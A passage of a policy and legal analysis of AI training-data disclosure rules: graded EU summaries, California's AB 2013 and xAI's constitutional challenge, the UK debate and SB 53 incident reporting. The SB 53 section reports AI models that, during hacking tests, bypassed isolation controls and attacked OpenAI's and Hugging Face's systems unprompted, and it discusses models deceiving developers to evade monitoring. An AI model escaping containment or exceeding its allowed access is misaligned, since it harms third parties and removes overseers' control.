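By early December the AI Accountability Lab's count had risen to 80. In August MiniMax had been the only Chinese developer with a summary, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had since published theirs. The Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the Lab could not find one. Fourteen are Google's and four are IBM's. IBM did very well in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a missing summary does not always mean that a developer is secretive. Some of the 46 may not need their own summary, because a developer can use one summary for several models trained on the same data. The tracker describes the AI Office's investigation as still under way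 and does not report any fines.

### How researchers graded the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) presented the Lab's grading method at an academic conference in June, in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They divided the form into small pieces of information and wrote 242 questions about them, such as whether the developer gives its name and, separately, its contact details. Each answer earns 1 point if sufficient, half a point if partly sufficient and none if missing or unclear. Important questions count for more. The scores combine into one percentage for transparency, meaning how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and another for usefulness, meaning how easily people can find, understand and act on the summary.

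When the researchers searched in January 2026, they found only four summaries. They added a similar document that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model but had not labeled as a summary under the AI Act.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI, which makes image models | 87.0% | 94.7% |
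| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft left out the section on user data. It answered the form's question about data sources by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Bielik lost points because its developers referred readers to outside papers for details of their public datasets instead of including those details in the summary.

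A developer can score highly by filling in the form well while revealing little about its data. Bria AI trained only on licensed material, for which the form requires very little detail, and the scoring method leaves out questions that do not apply. Its summary could earn 94.7% for usefulness even though a photographer could not learn from it whose pictures Bria had licensed. The scoring also rewards developers for completing optional fields, so a company can meet every legal requirement and still lose points.

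Five documents are too few to support conclusions about the industry, and the sample included no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI because none existed. One researcher scored each document and a second checked the scores, so their complete agreement is weaker evidence than if they had scored the documents separately. The results do show that developers could do a good job of completing the form months before the AI Office could fine them.

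### Five developers compared

OpenAI has published summaries under both laws, so its disclosures under each can be compared. Its Californian page names no datasets or websites. OpenAI states there that it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. It released GPT-3 in 2020, so the 2021 date presumably refers only to systems that the Californian law covers. OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra is more informative, because it names Common Crawl and OpenAI's own crawler. The EU form has separate fields for these details, and a company can be fined for leaving them blank.

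The law firm Goodwin (2026) says Anthropic's California disclosure is more structured than OpenAI's, and expects other developers to follow these two companies. *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that neither disclosure gives details about particular datasets. If other developers do follow them, very general summaries will become normal in California without any court deciding that they satisfy the statute.

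The next table compares EU summaries from four leading companies and one open developer. It gives the Lab's grades from early December, with transparency first and usefulness second.

| Summary | Grades | What an author could learn | What a researcher could learn | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+, D+ | Which crawler to block in future, but not whether it visited a given site | That the text exceeds 10 trillion tokens, and its broad types | Very little beyond the scale |
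| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C, D+ | Not which websites it crawled | How its description changes from one model to the next | At most, a rough idea of those changes |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+, C | Not which model in the family used which data | Little about why related models differ | Very little |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C, C | Not which websites it crawled | Little about how xAI removed illegal material | Very little |
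| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A, A+ | Which public datasets to search for a work | Where to get the same datasets | The same, though anyone could already download them |

In August the Lab found that no developer had listed the domains it crawled, although the form explicitly requires this. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had collected users' comments to train Claude, but Anthropic did not disclose in its summaries whether Reddit was among its sources. Most developers also named Common Crawl without saying which of its dated collections they had used, so authors cannot tell which collection to search for their own websites.

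The companies' summaries have different faults. Google covered a family of models in one document, even where the models differ significantly. Anthropic wrote separate summaries for related models, which makes comparison easier, but used vague wording such as "some data was collected up to" a certain date. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters, which leaves it unclear whether it did. The Lab also had trouble finding many of the summaries. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

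The Swiss AI Initiative can be open about Apertus more easily than OpenAI can about GPT-6 Astra. It is a public research project, so it has less to lose commercially, and authors who find their work in its data have a less wealthy defendant to sue. Its summary is still a useful benchmark because it shows that developers can use the form to provide information that outsiders can check.

### Are the summaries too vague to use?

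Some of the vagueness comes from the form. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the AI Office for choosing broad ranges instead of the exact figures the group had proposed for the size and composition of datasets. A researcher could not learn even from a perfect summary how much of the training text was in Polish, for example, because developers must describe the languages but don't have to give the share of each.

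Developers also leave out information that the form requires, and the AI Office can address this without changing the law. If OpenAI or Anthropic published its domain list, a newspaper could look for its own site and decide whether to complain, negotiate a licence or sue. The list could also reveal the use of pirate libraries, because it ranks domains by the amount of material taken and such libraries are very large. The Lab found that none of the data sources currently at issue in AI copyright lawsuits appeared in the summaries.

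Fear of being sued may explain some of the omissions. Orr compares the summaries to what the legal scholar Evelyn Douek calls "transparency theater", meaning disclosure that looks like accountability but gives outsiders little to act on. This is a fair description of OpenAI's Californian page but too harsh for the better EU summaries, such as the one for Apertus.

#### What went in, but not why

Orr's main objection, that a list of contents does not explain the choices behind it, would apply even to a detailed list. Companies make important choices about which pages a crawler visits first, which documents to filter out and what counts as good quality. Research on web crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites run by institutions. A summary written afterwards makes the selection process look more orderly than it was.

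AB 2013 requires developers to explain how their data serves the system's purpose (topic 2) and why they cleaned or changed it (topic 9). OpenAI answers that data helps its systems "better understand human language and the world" and that processing improves the models' performance and accuracy, which almost any developer could write. The EU form deliberately leaves out most of this information, because developers don't have to disclose how they selected data to make a model more capable.

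An author who wants to know whether a company copied a book needs only the contents of the training data, not the reasons for choosing them. A researcher who wants to know why a model performs badly in Welsh would also want to see the filtering rules, because a filter may have removed most of the Welsh pages by mistake. But publishing every rule would reveal some of developers' best trade secrets. A reasonable compromise would be to require developers to explain briefly any filter that removes a large share of the material in a language or from a type of source, without giving the exact settings.

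#### Would more detail expose secrets?

Developers reply that anything more specific would help their rivals. The form already addresses much of this concern, since it does not require developers to disclose the mix of sources, the names of licensors or the methods for choosing data. Most of what it does require is information that rivals could guess, such as the use of Common Crawl, or that is already public.

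The domain list is the hardest part of the form to judge. Competitors probably already know the largest sites, so a list of a few hundred would reveal little. A list of a million domains could include specialised sites that a developer had spent months finding. It would still not show how often the model trained on each site or which pages survived filtering, so a rival would have to repeat much of the work. The Commission could help by settling how to read the 10% rule. It could also make the voluntary request system compulsory for domains that are not on the list, so that website owners could get an answer about their own sites without competitors seeing the other unlisted domains.

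### What compliance costs a small developer

A large company can assign lawyers and engineers to these forms, but a start-up may have to take its only data engineer off other work. The EU's main concession to small firms is the shorter domain list. A firm that modifies someone else's model has to describe only the data it added. The Californian law arguably works the same way, since it covers the data "used by the developer".

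Most of the early evidence suggests that small developers can write adequate summaries. Hugging Face, SpeakLeash and Bria AI all published good EU summaries before OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had published any. In early December the Lab gave its highest grades to Pleias, a small French company. Summarizing a few well-documented public datasets probably takes less work than summarizing many private deals and years of crawling. But these developers may not be typical, because small firms that found the form too difficult might not have published anything. Blankvoort and colleagues also had trouble working out the ideal answers to some questions, and recommended that the AI Office improve the form. The Swiss team told them that their scoring method could help small and open developers fill it in.

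The fines could be harder on small firms than the paperwork. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €5 million could in principle be fined three times its annual revenue, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined at most 3%, or €300 million. The AI Office would probably not fine a start-up that much for an incomplete form, but a lower limit for small firms would rule it out.

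### California's proposal for records of individual works

California Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 412, would go further by requiring developers to keep records of the registered copyrighted works they train on, so that copyright owners could find out whether a model had used theirs. The February 2025 text published by the California Legislature would let owners recover at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. A start-up that failed to answer 5,000 owners could therefore owe at least $5 million.

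The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued in 2025 that developers could not comply. Copyright does not depend on registration, and nothing on a web page shows whether its author has registered it. The US Copyright Office's public catalogue gives details such as titles and names but has no searchable copies of the works. A developer with billions of web pages could not reliably match them to the catalogue, especially where a page quotes a registered poem or reproduces a registered picture without naming it.

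EFF also expected the bill to strengthen the largest companies, because Google or OpenAI could pay for lawyers, licences and the occasional lawsuit, while a start-up or a small research group might give up on training its own model. EFF thought the courts, which were already hearing cases on the question, should first decide whether training counts as fair use.

Supporters, including groups that represent artists and performers, replied that developers choose what to collect and should be able to account for it. Amendments made the task more manageable by focusing on works a developer knew it had used and by letting owners submit requests with information that identifies the work. The California Legislature records four rounds of changes between late February and late April 2025 alone.

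EFF is right that developers could not identify every registered work in advance, but its argument is much weaker against a duty to respond to requests. An owner who supplies the text of a book gives the developer something to search for, and developers already compare billions of documents when they remove duplicates. Searching would still cost money, and matching images or music is harder than matching text, but a developer could use the same tools for every request. The state could also let small firms charge a modest fee or take longer to reply. The federal TRAIN Act similarly requires the rightsholder to start the process.

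AB 412 appears to have failed. The Assembly passed it in 2025, but Bauer-Kahan put it on hold in the state Senate until 2026. The legislature's two-year session ended on 31 August 2026, and bills that have not passed by then lapse and must start again as new bills. In late October, Orr still described AB 2013, which requires high-level summaries, as California's law on the subject.

### The debate in the United Kingdom

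The UK has no equivalent of either law. In December 2024 the government proposed letting developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, and requiring them to be more open about what they used. Musicians, writers and publishers strongly opposed the opt-out. In 2025 the House of Lords tried several times to add a transparency duty to a data bill, but the House of Commons rejected it. The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 only required ministers to report on the subject, including how developers should disclose their sources.

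The government published that report in March 2026 and no longer favoured the opt-out plan. It preferred to develop good practice on transparency with the industry before deciding whether to legislate. British authors can read the summaries that developers must publish for the EU, but they cannot ask a British regulator to correct them.

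## Constitutional limits on forced disclosure in the United States

xAI sued to block California's training-data law, AB 2013, on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. The company argues that the law breaches two limits in the US Constitution. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and trade secrets can be property. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, so it limits what a state can make a company say. Neither amendment rules out disclosure laws in general. American companies routinely report their accidents, finances and use of chemicals to the government, which publishes many of the reports.

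### Monsanto's pesticide research

The leading case on trade secrets as property is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto made pesticides and needed a federal registration to sell them, so it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its research on each product's effects on health and the environment. This research had cost more than $23 million. In 1978 Congress changed the law so that the EPA could publish much of it and rely on it when a competitor applied to register a similar product. Monsanto argued that the change amounted to a taking of its property.

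The Court agreed that the research could be property, because state law protected it as a trade secret. It then considered what Monsanto could reasonably have expected the EPA to do with the research, which depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted it.

| When Monsanto submitted the research | What the law said about confidentiality | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise to companies | No |
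| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA could not disclose trade secrets that a company had marked | Yes, for trade secrets |
| After 30 September 1978 | The EPA could publish most safety research | No |

Before October 1972, it was already a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authority. The Court did not treat that as a promise to Monsanto, because Congress could authorise disclosure at any time and the government had long regulated pesticides. From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide law explicitly promised confidentiality. Monsanto had relied on that promise, so breaking it would be a taking. After 1978, Monsanto knew what the EPA might do with its research and submitted it anyway to sell pesticides, so disclosure would not be a taking.

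Monsanto could not get a court order to stop publication, even for the research from 1972 to 1978. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take property for public use if it pays, so Monsanto had to claim compensation afterwards.

The Court added in a footnote that a company can bring a takings claim only for losing an advantage over competitors, not for sales it loses because the public learns of a product's harmful side effects. By the same logic, an AI developer that had to publish a failed safety test could not demand compensation for customers it lost as a result, although it might have a claim if competitors copied the design of a safeguard it had to disclose.

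### Cigarette recipes and drug prices

Companies did better in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, which the First Circuit federal appeals court decided in 2002. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to tell the state what was in each brand of cigarette, in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if doing so might reduce risks to public health. The companies already gave the federal government, in confidence, a combined list that did not show which ingredients went into which brand.

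The court found a taking even though Massachusetts had never explicitly promised to keep the recipes secret, which under *Monsanto* might suggest that the companies should have lost. The companies had guarded their recipes for decades, and publication would have destroyed much of the recipes' value. According to the lead opinion, a state that destroys valuable trade secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect". *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes this passage.

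The cases also differ in what the companies got in return. Monsanto disclosed its research to get a registration, while the tobacco companies would have had to disclose their recipes just to keep selling a legal product. xAI's position is closer to that of the tobacco companies, because it needs no licence to release a chatbot.

Courts in California must follow the Ninth Circuit's decisions, not the First Circuit's. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) concerned an Oregon law that makes drug companies report their costs, profits and reasons for large price rises. Oregon publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By December 2023, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and Oregon had not published any of them. The court rejected the drug companies' argument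 that any use of the public-interest exception would be a taking.

The court treated the claim as a regulatory taking. The government must always pay when it seizes or physically occupies property, which is called a per se taking. When it only regulates property, courts decide whether it must pay by weighing three factors from *Penn Central* (1978): the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

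xAI makes both kinds of claim. It argues that a trade secret consists of the power to keep others out, so forced publication is as much a seizure as taking land. A Ninth Circuit panel is unlikely to accept this after *Stolfi*, because panels normally have to follow earlier ones. xAI has a better argument under *Penn Central*. Oregon considers trade-secret claims before it publishes anything, but AB 2013 gives developers no way to mark information as confidential.

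The Supreme Court may change these rules. PhRMA (2026), the drug companies' trade association, has asked it to decide whether firms in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret. xAI supported PhRMA in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

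### Why it matters when xAI built its models

AB 2013 covers models released since 1 January 2022, even those that few people still use. The legislature began considering the bill only in January 2024, and the governor signed it that September. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that applying the law to older models could strengthen a takings claim, because developers did not know about the disclosure duty when they built them.

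xAI began developing models in March 2023, so it has no grievance about 2022. It released Grok-1 in November 2023, before the bill existed, and Grok-2 in August 2024, while the bill was before the legislature. Grok-3 and Grok-4 followed in 2025, after the bill had become law. xAI could have planned for disclosure when it released those two, much as Monsanto could after 1978.

xAI's takings claim is therefore strongest for Grok-1. But Grok-1's data is probably worth the least to competitors by now, unless xAI used the same unusual sources again. A takings claim needs both a reasonable expectation of secrecy and something valuable to lose, and xAI may not have both for any one model.

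xAI says its expectation came from state and federal trade-secret law, which protected its data in 2023. *Monsanto* makes that argument difficult. State law had protected Monsanto's research as a trade secret all along, yet the Supreme Court found no taking for the research it submitted before 1972. xAI can reply that the government had regulated pesticides for decades, while hardly any law regulated AI training data in 2023. California could avoid much of the dispute by exempting models released before September 2024, at the cost of leaving authors without information about some of the models they are suing over.

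### Three tests for compelled speech

Courts use three tests to decide whether the government may compel speech. The one they choose often decides the case.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The speech is not commercial | It has a compelling interest and uses narrowly tailored means |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | The speech is commercial | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
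| *Zauderer* | The speech is commercial, purely factual and uncontroversial | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome |

Few laws survive strict scrutiny. The other two tests take their names from Supreme Court cases about advertising. In *Central Hudson* (1980) the Court struck down New York's ban on an electricity company's advertisements encouraging people to use more power. In *Zauderer* (1985) it upheld a rule that if lawyers advertised that clients who lost paid no fee, they also had to say that those clients might still owe other costs.

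Judges therefore begin by deciding whether the speech is commercial. An offer to sell something clearly is. The Ninth Circuit also treats some factual statements about a product or transaction as commercial speech, but it has had trouble deciding how broad that category is.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) it considered a Californian law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and similar content. The court found that these reports would reveal the companies' opinions on contested subjects. It applied strict scrutiny and ruled for X, another of Musk's companies. A year later, in *Stolfi*, the majority held that drug companies' reasons for raising their prices were commercial speech, because they were economic information about particular products. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on this point and argued that the majority had in effect overruled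 *X Corp.*

Even if speech is commercial, judges disagree about when the lighter *Zauderer* test applies. Some apply it to any plain fact about a product, while others mostly limit it to misleading advertisements, the context in which it arose. A fact can also be too controversial for the test to apply. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law requiring pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients about state-funded abortions.

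#### The climate ruling of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, nine days before it heard xAI's appeal, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with over $500 million to report their financial risks from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

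The judges distinguished between kinds of emissions. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines Scope 1 as emissions from a company's own sources, Scope 2 as those from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 as those from other sources it does not control, such as suppliers and customers. The majority held that Scope 1 and 2 disclosures were commercial speech because they conveyed facts about the company's own operations that mattered to investors, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). These disclosure requirements probably survive intermediate scrutiny. The majority relied partly on studies in which compulsory reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

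Disclosures of Scope 3 emissions were too remote from a company's own business to count as commercial speech, and the requirement to make them probably fails strict scrutiny. SB 261 probably fails it too, because it requires "subjective ideological assessments" from companies. These findings are preliminary, and WilmerHale expected one side or the other to seek further review.

Most of AB 2013's twelve topics resemble Scopes 1 and 2. A developer knows roughly how much data it used and when it collected the data, and it can report both without taking a position. The data's sources and owners are third parties, but the developer chose to use their material, so it does not have to estimate what others did.

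The two topics that require companies to give reasons, on the data's purpose and its cleaning, are more doubtful, because under *X Corp.* a company's reasons can be protected opinions. But a reason such as "we removed duplicates to save computing time" is hardly ideological. A court could strike down these two topics and keep the rest if it decided that the law could work without them.

### What Judge Bernal decided

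xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing AB 2013 against it while the case continued. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court for central California, heard argument on 23 February 2026 and refused the injunction on 4 March.

On the property claim, Bernal found that xAI had described its secrets too generally. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, the company offered no proof of a unique dataset, a specific size or a proprietary process that disclosure would destroy. If the law later took a trade secret, xAI could sue the state for compensation. Although a company must describe a secret to protect it, courts can receive such evidence under seal, so xAI could have given the judge a few examples without revealing them to its competitors.

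xAI had also published a short disclosure that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. It feared that California would find this inadequate and demand more. The state had not done so, and OpenAI and Anthropic had posted general summaries without suing. xAI's position has become harder since then, because it has published a summary for Grok 4.5 under EU law that covers some of the same subjects. It can no longer claim secrecy for anything in that document.

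The speech ruling was closer than some accounts suggest. In the order, quoted at length in the Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech because it gives people facts that help them choose between AI models. For example, he wrote, someone might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to influence its models' opinions by exposing "biased" data. Bernal found nothing in the law's text to support this and noted that the phrase xAI quoted came from a trade union federation's arguments for the bill.

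The judge considered the *Zauderer* test but applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, he found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. He did not find that AB 2013 would probably survive. Evidence might still show that general summaries do little for consumers, or that the law requires more disclosure than necessary.

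Bernal also rejected xAI's claim that the law is too vague to follow. xAI had argued that a "high-level summary" could mean 100 words or 100 pages. The judge thought the law's list of topics made the duty clear enough, but he left open the possibility of ruling differently once there was more evidence.

### The arguments on appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

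xAI's best argument is that AB 2013 helps the wrong people. Customers mostly care how well a model works, and the company already publishes test results in documents called model cards. A competitor, by contrast, has the engineers to make use of a list of sources. Suppose xAI trained a legal assistant on court documents from a source that others had overlooked. Few customers would recognise the source's significance, but a rival could collect the same documents within days.

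xAI also argues that the law favours some viewpoints because it exempts models used for security, aviation and defence. Sokhansanj finds this weak, since an exemption for aircraft software does not obviously favour anyone's opinion.

In response to the free speech objection, California Attorney General Rob Bonta told the court that facts which help people choose an AI product are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state could also argue that many useful disclosures mean little to most customers. Few people read a company's accounts, but analysts and journalists do, and their readers benefit.

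Several outside groups support the state, notably the Knight Institute at Columbia University, which exists to defend free speech. The Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief arguing that large technology companies control information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws help people make decisions as consumers and citizens. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed another brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

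Each side has trouble reconciling its argument on the property claim with its argument on the First Amendment claim. California defends AB 2013 against the property claim partly by arguing that a summary has to reveal very little. But if OpenAI's few paragraphs are enough to comply, it's hard to see how the law "directly advances" consumers' interests, as *Central Hudson* requires. xAI says the information is very valuable to experts at competing firms, so it has to explain why experts advising the public would learn nothing from it.

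California's position would also be stronger if it had evidence like the emissions studies in the climate case. AB 2013 has been in force for less than a year, and most of the summaries so far are too vague to test whether better ones would change what people buy.

Judge Danielle Forrest asked at the hearing where the state's power to demand information would end, which is the hardest question for California to answer. If a state could demand any fact that might help a customer choose, it could require a restaurant to publish its recipes or a newspaper to describe how it picks its stories.

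The Ninth Circuit's other cases suggest that a state can require a company to disclose facts about its own product, but not its opinions on contested subjects or facts about distant third parties. They also suggest that the state needs a better reason than "consumer curiosity", a phrase Bernal quoted. Those limits would probably protect the newspaper, because its choice of stories is protected speech. The restaurant would need to rely on the property claim or argue that a list of allergens serves diners as well as the recipe. Similarly, xAI could argue that California should ask about particular risks, such as personal data or gaps in medical knowledge, instead of the whole dataset.

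### What each ruling would mean

An injunction would formally protect only xAI, because its speech and property claims concern how the law applies to xAI. But the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would bind federal trial courts in nine western states, including California, where most leading developers are headquartered. Other companies could use the same arguments.

| Ruling | Public summaries of training data | Published safety frameworks | Confidential filings |
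|---|---|---|---|
| xAI has not yet proved enough | AB 2013 stays in force while the case continues | Little change | Little change |
| Facts about training data are commercial speech | Most of the twelve topics are fairly safe | Test results are safer, but forecasts of risk remain doubtful | Factual reports are safer |
| The summaries are commercial speech but help consumers too little | The state must write a more useful or narrower law | States need evidence that frameworks help | Probably safe, because officials can show how they use them |
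| The summaries are not commercial speech | AB 2013 probably fails | Serious danger | Some danger |
| Publication takes trade secrets | The state must allow redactions or pay | Little change where the law allows redactions | Little change while they stay confidential |

A ruling against AB 2013 on free-speech grounds would damage disclosure laws more than one on property grounds. Sokhansanj points out that California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, lets them redact trade secrets. The legislature could remove most of the property problem by adding the same clause to AB 2013, but a speech problem would be harder to fix. xAI wants the courts to confine *Zauderer* to advertising, and Sokhansanj warns that this could also weaken New York's AI safety law and many financial, environmental and health disclosure requirements.

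#### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is more exposed to a First Amendment claim than a summary of training data, because it mixes facts with judgments. It might report that the model failed three of 40 tests, which is a fact about the developer's own product, and also that the developer considers a catastrophe unlikely, which is an opinion on a question that divides experts. The climate ruling upheld duties to report measured emissions but not to assess future climate risks, and a court could apply much the same distinction to a safety framework.

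Safety frameworks differ from the reports required by SB 261 in ways that favour the state. Those reports cover how a changing climate might affect a company's business, while a safety framework concerns dangers from the developer's own product, which makes it more like a warning label. Legislators can make a disclosure law more likely to survive a constitutional challenge by requiring developers to report what they tested, what happened and which safeguards they use, and by letting them explain their judgments in their own words. But a developer could then say little about how dangerous it believes its model to be.

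#### Reports to the government

Courts may review a disclosure law less strictly if the state publishes the information instead of the company. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post their own training-data summaries, while Oregon's law requires drug companies to report to the state, which then publishes the reports. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit saw "several compelling reasons" not to presume that such reporting requirements need strict scrutiny, although it decided the case by treating the reports as commercial speech. It drew partly on a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of their money reached charity. The Supreme Court suggested that the state could publish the fundraisers' financial reports itself. California could likewise have developers file their summaries with an agency that posts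 them online, which would give readers the same information.

A disclosure law can face a constitutional challenge even if the reports it requires are confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required online businesses to report to the state on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The reports were confidential, but companies still had to give opinions on which content was harmful. An AI law that required developers to judge whether their chatbots spread misinformation could fail for the same reason, but a requirement to report the theft of a model's weights almost certainly would not.

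Publishing reports that companies filed in confidence can raise a problem under the Fifth Amendment. Under *Monsanto*, companies have the most protection where the government has explicitly promised secrecy. The FRONTIER Act would promise to keep licensed auditors' reports from the public. If Congress passed it and later decided to publish the reports, the government might have to pay for any trade secrets filed under that promise, but not for those in reports filed after the change. A legislature that may later want to release such material should put an expiry date on the promise from the start.

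## Safety and training information that governments receive in confidence

Laws that require confidential filings limit what officials may do with the information. They usually also exempt it from public-records requests, because otherwise a competitor could ask for a copy.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, is the American model for this arrangement. It follows the "trust but verify" approach first outlined in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then check the companies' claims. Officials can check only the information they receive, so their oversight depends heavily on which events companies must report.

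### One incident under SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full ability. The models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of the company's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face.

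The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI's revenue is well above that threshold, and its leading models almost certainly used enough computing operations to qualify.

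A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to the model weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
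3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so only the fourth definition comes close to covering it. Whether it applies would depend on whether the models deceived OpenAI or merely found a gap in its defences, and on how much the attack revealed about the risk of catastrophe. The state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to Mission Local's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

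Another large gap in SB 53's definitions is that a company would not have to tell the state if a foreign intelligence service copied its most capable model and hurt nobody.

If the attack had instead spread to a hospital's computers and injured a patient, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. If OpenAI had found an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the act would have given it 24 hours to warn whichever authority suited the danger, such as the police. Brookings differs from the act in describing both deadlines as applying to reports to the Office.

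The report can be brief. The Office's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The act does not require the developer to explain the cause or what it has fixed. If the developer learns more, it may file an amended report but does not have to.

The Office must review the report. The Office or the state's attorney general may then send it to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Neither a journalist nor the injured patient would have a right to a copy, because the act exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act. From 1 January 2027 the Office must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

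A large frontier developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but the act sets no penalty for them.

Large developers must also send the Office, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are confidential too, and the Office must limit access to staff who need to know. They could be more useful than the incident reports, since the Hugging Face attack began during internal testing, but a company's assessment of possible harms cannot replace an account of an actual incident.

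The attack changed some minds about the law. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom told state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

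### What developers may black out

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report summarising its risk assessments. They may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without revealing its contents. They must also keep the full text for five years.

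A developer could publish that its model helped testers plan a biological attack, but remove the instructions the model gave. Readers could better judge whether the redaction made sense if a note said the missing paragraph contained "hazardous technical detail" rather than just "confidential information".

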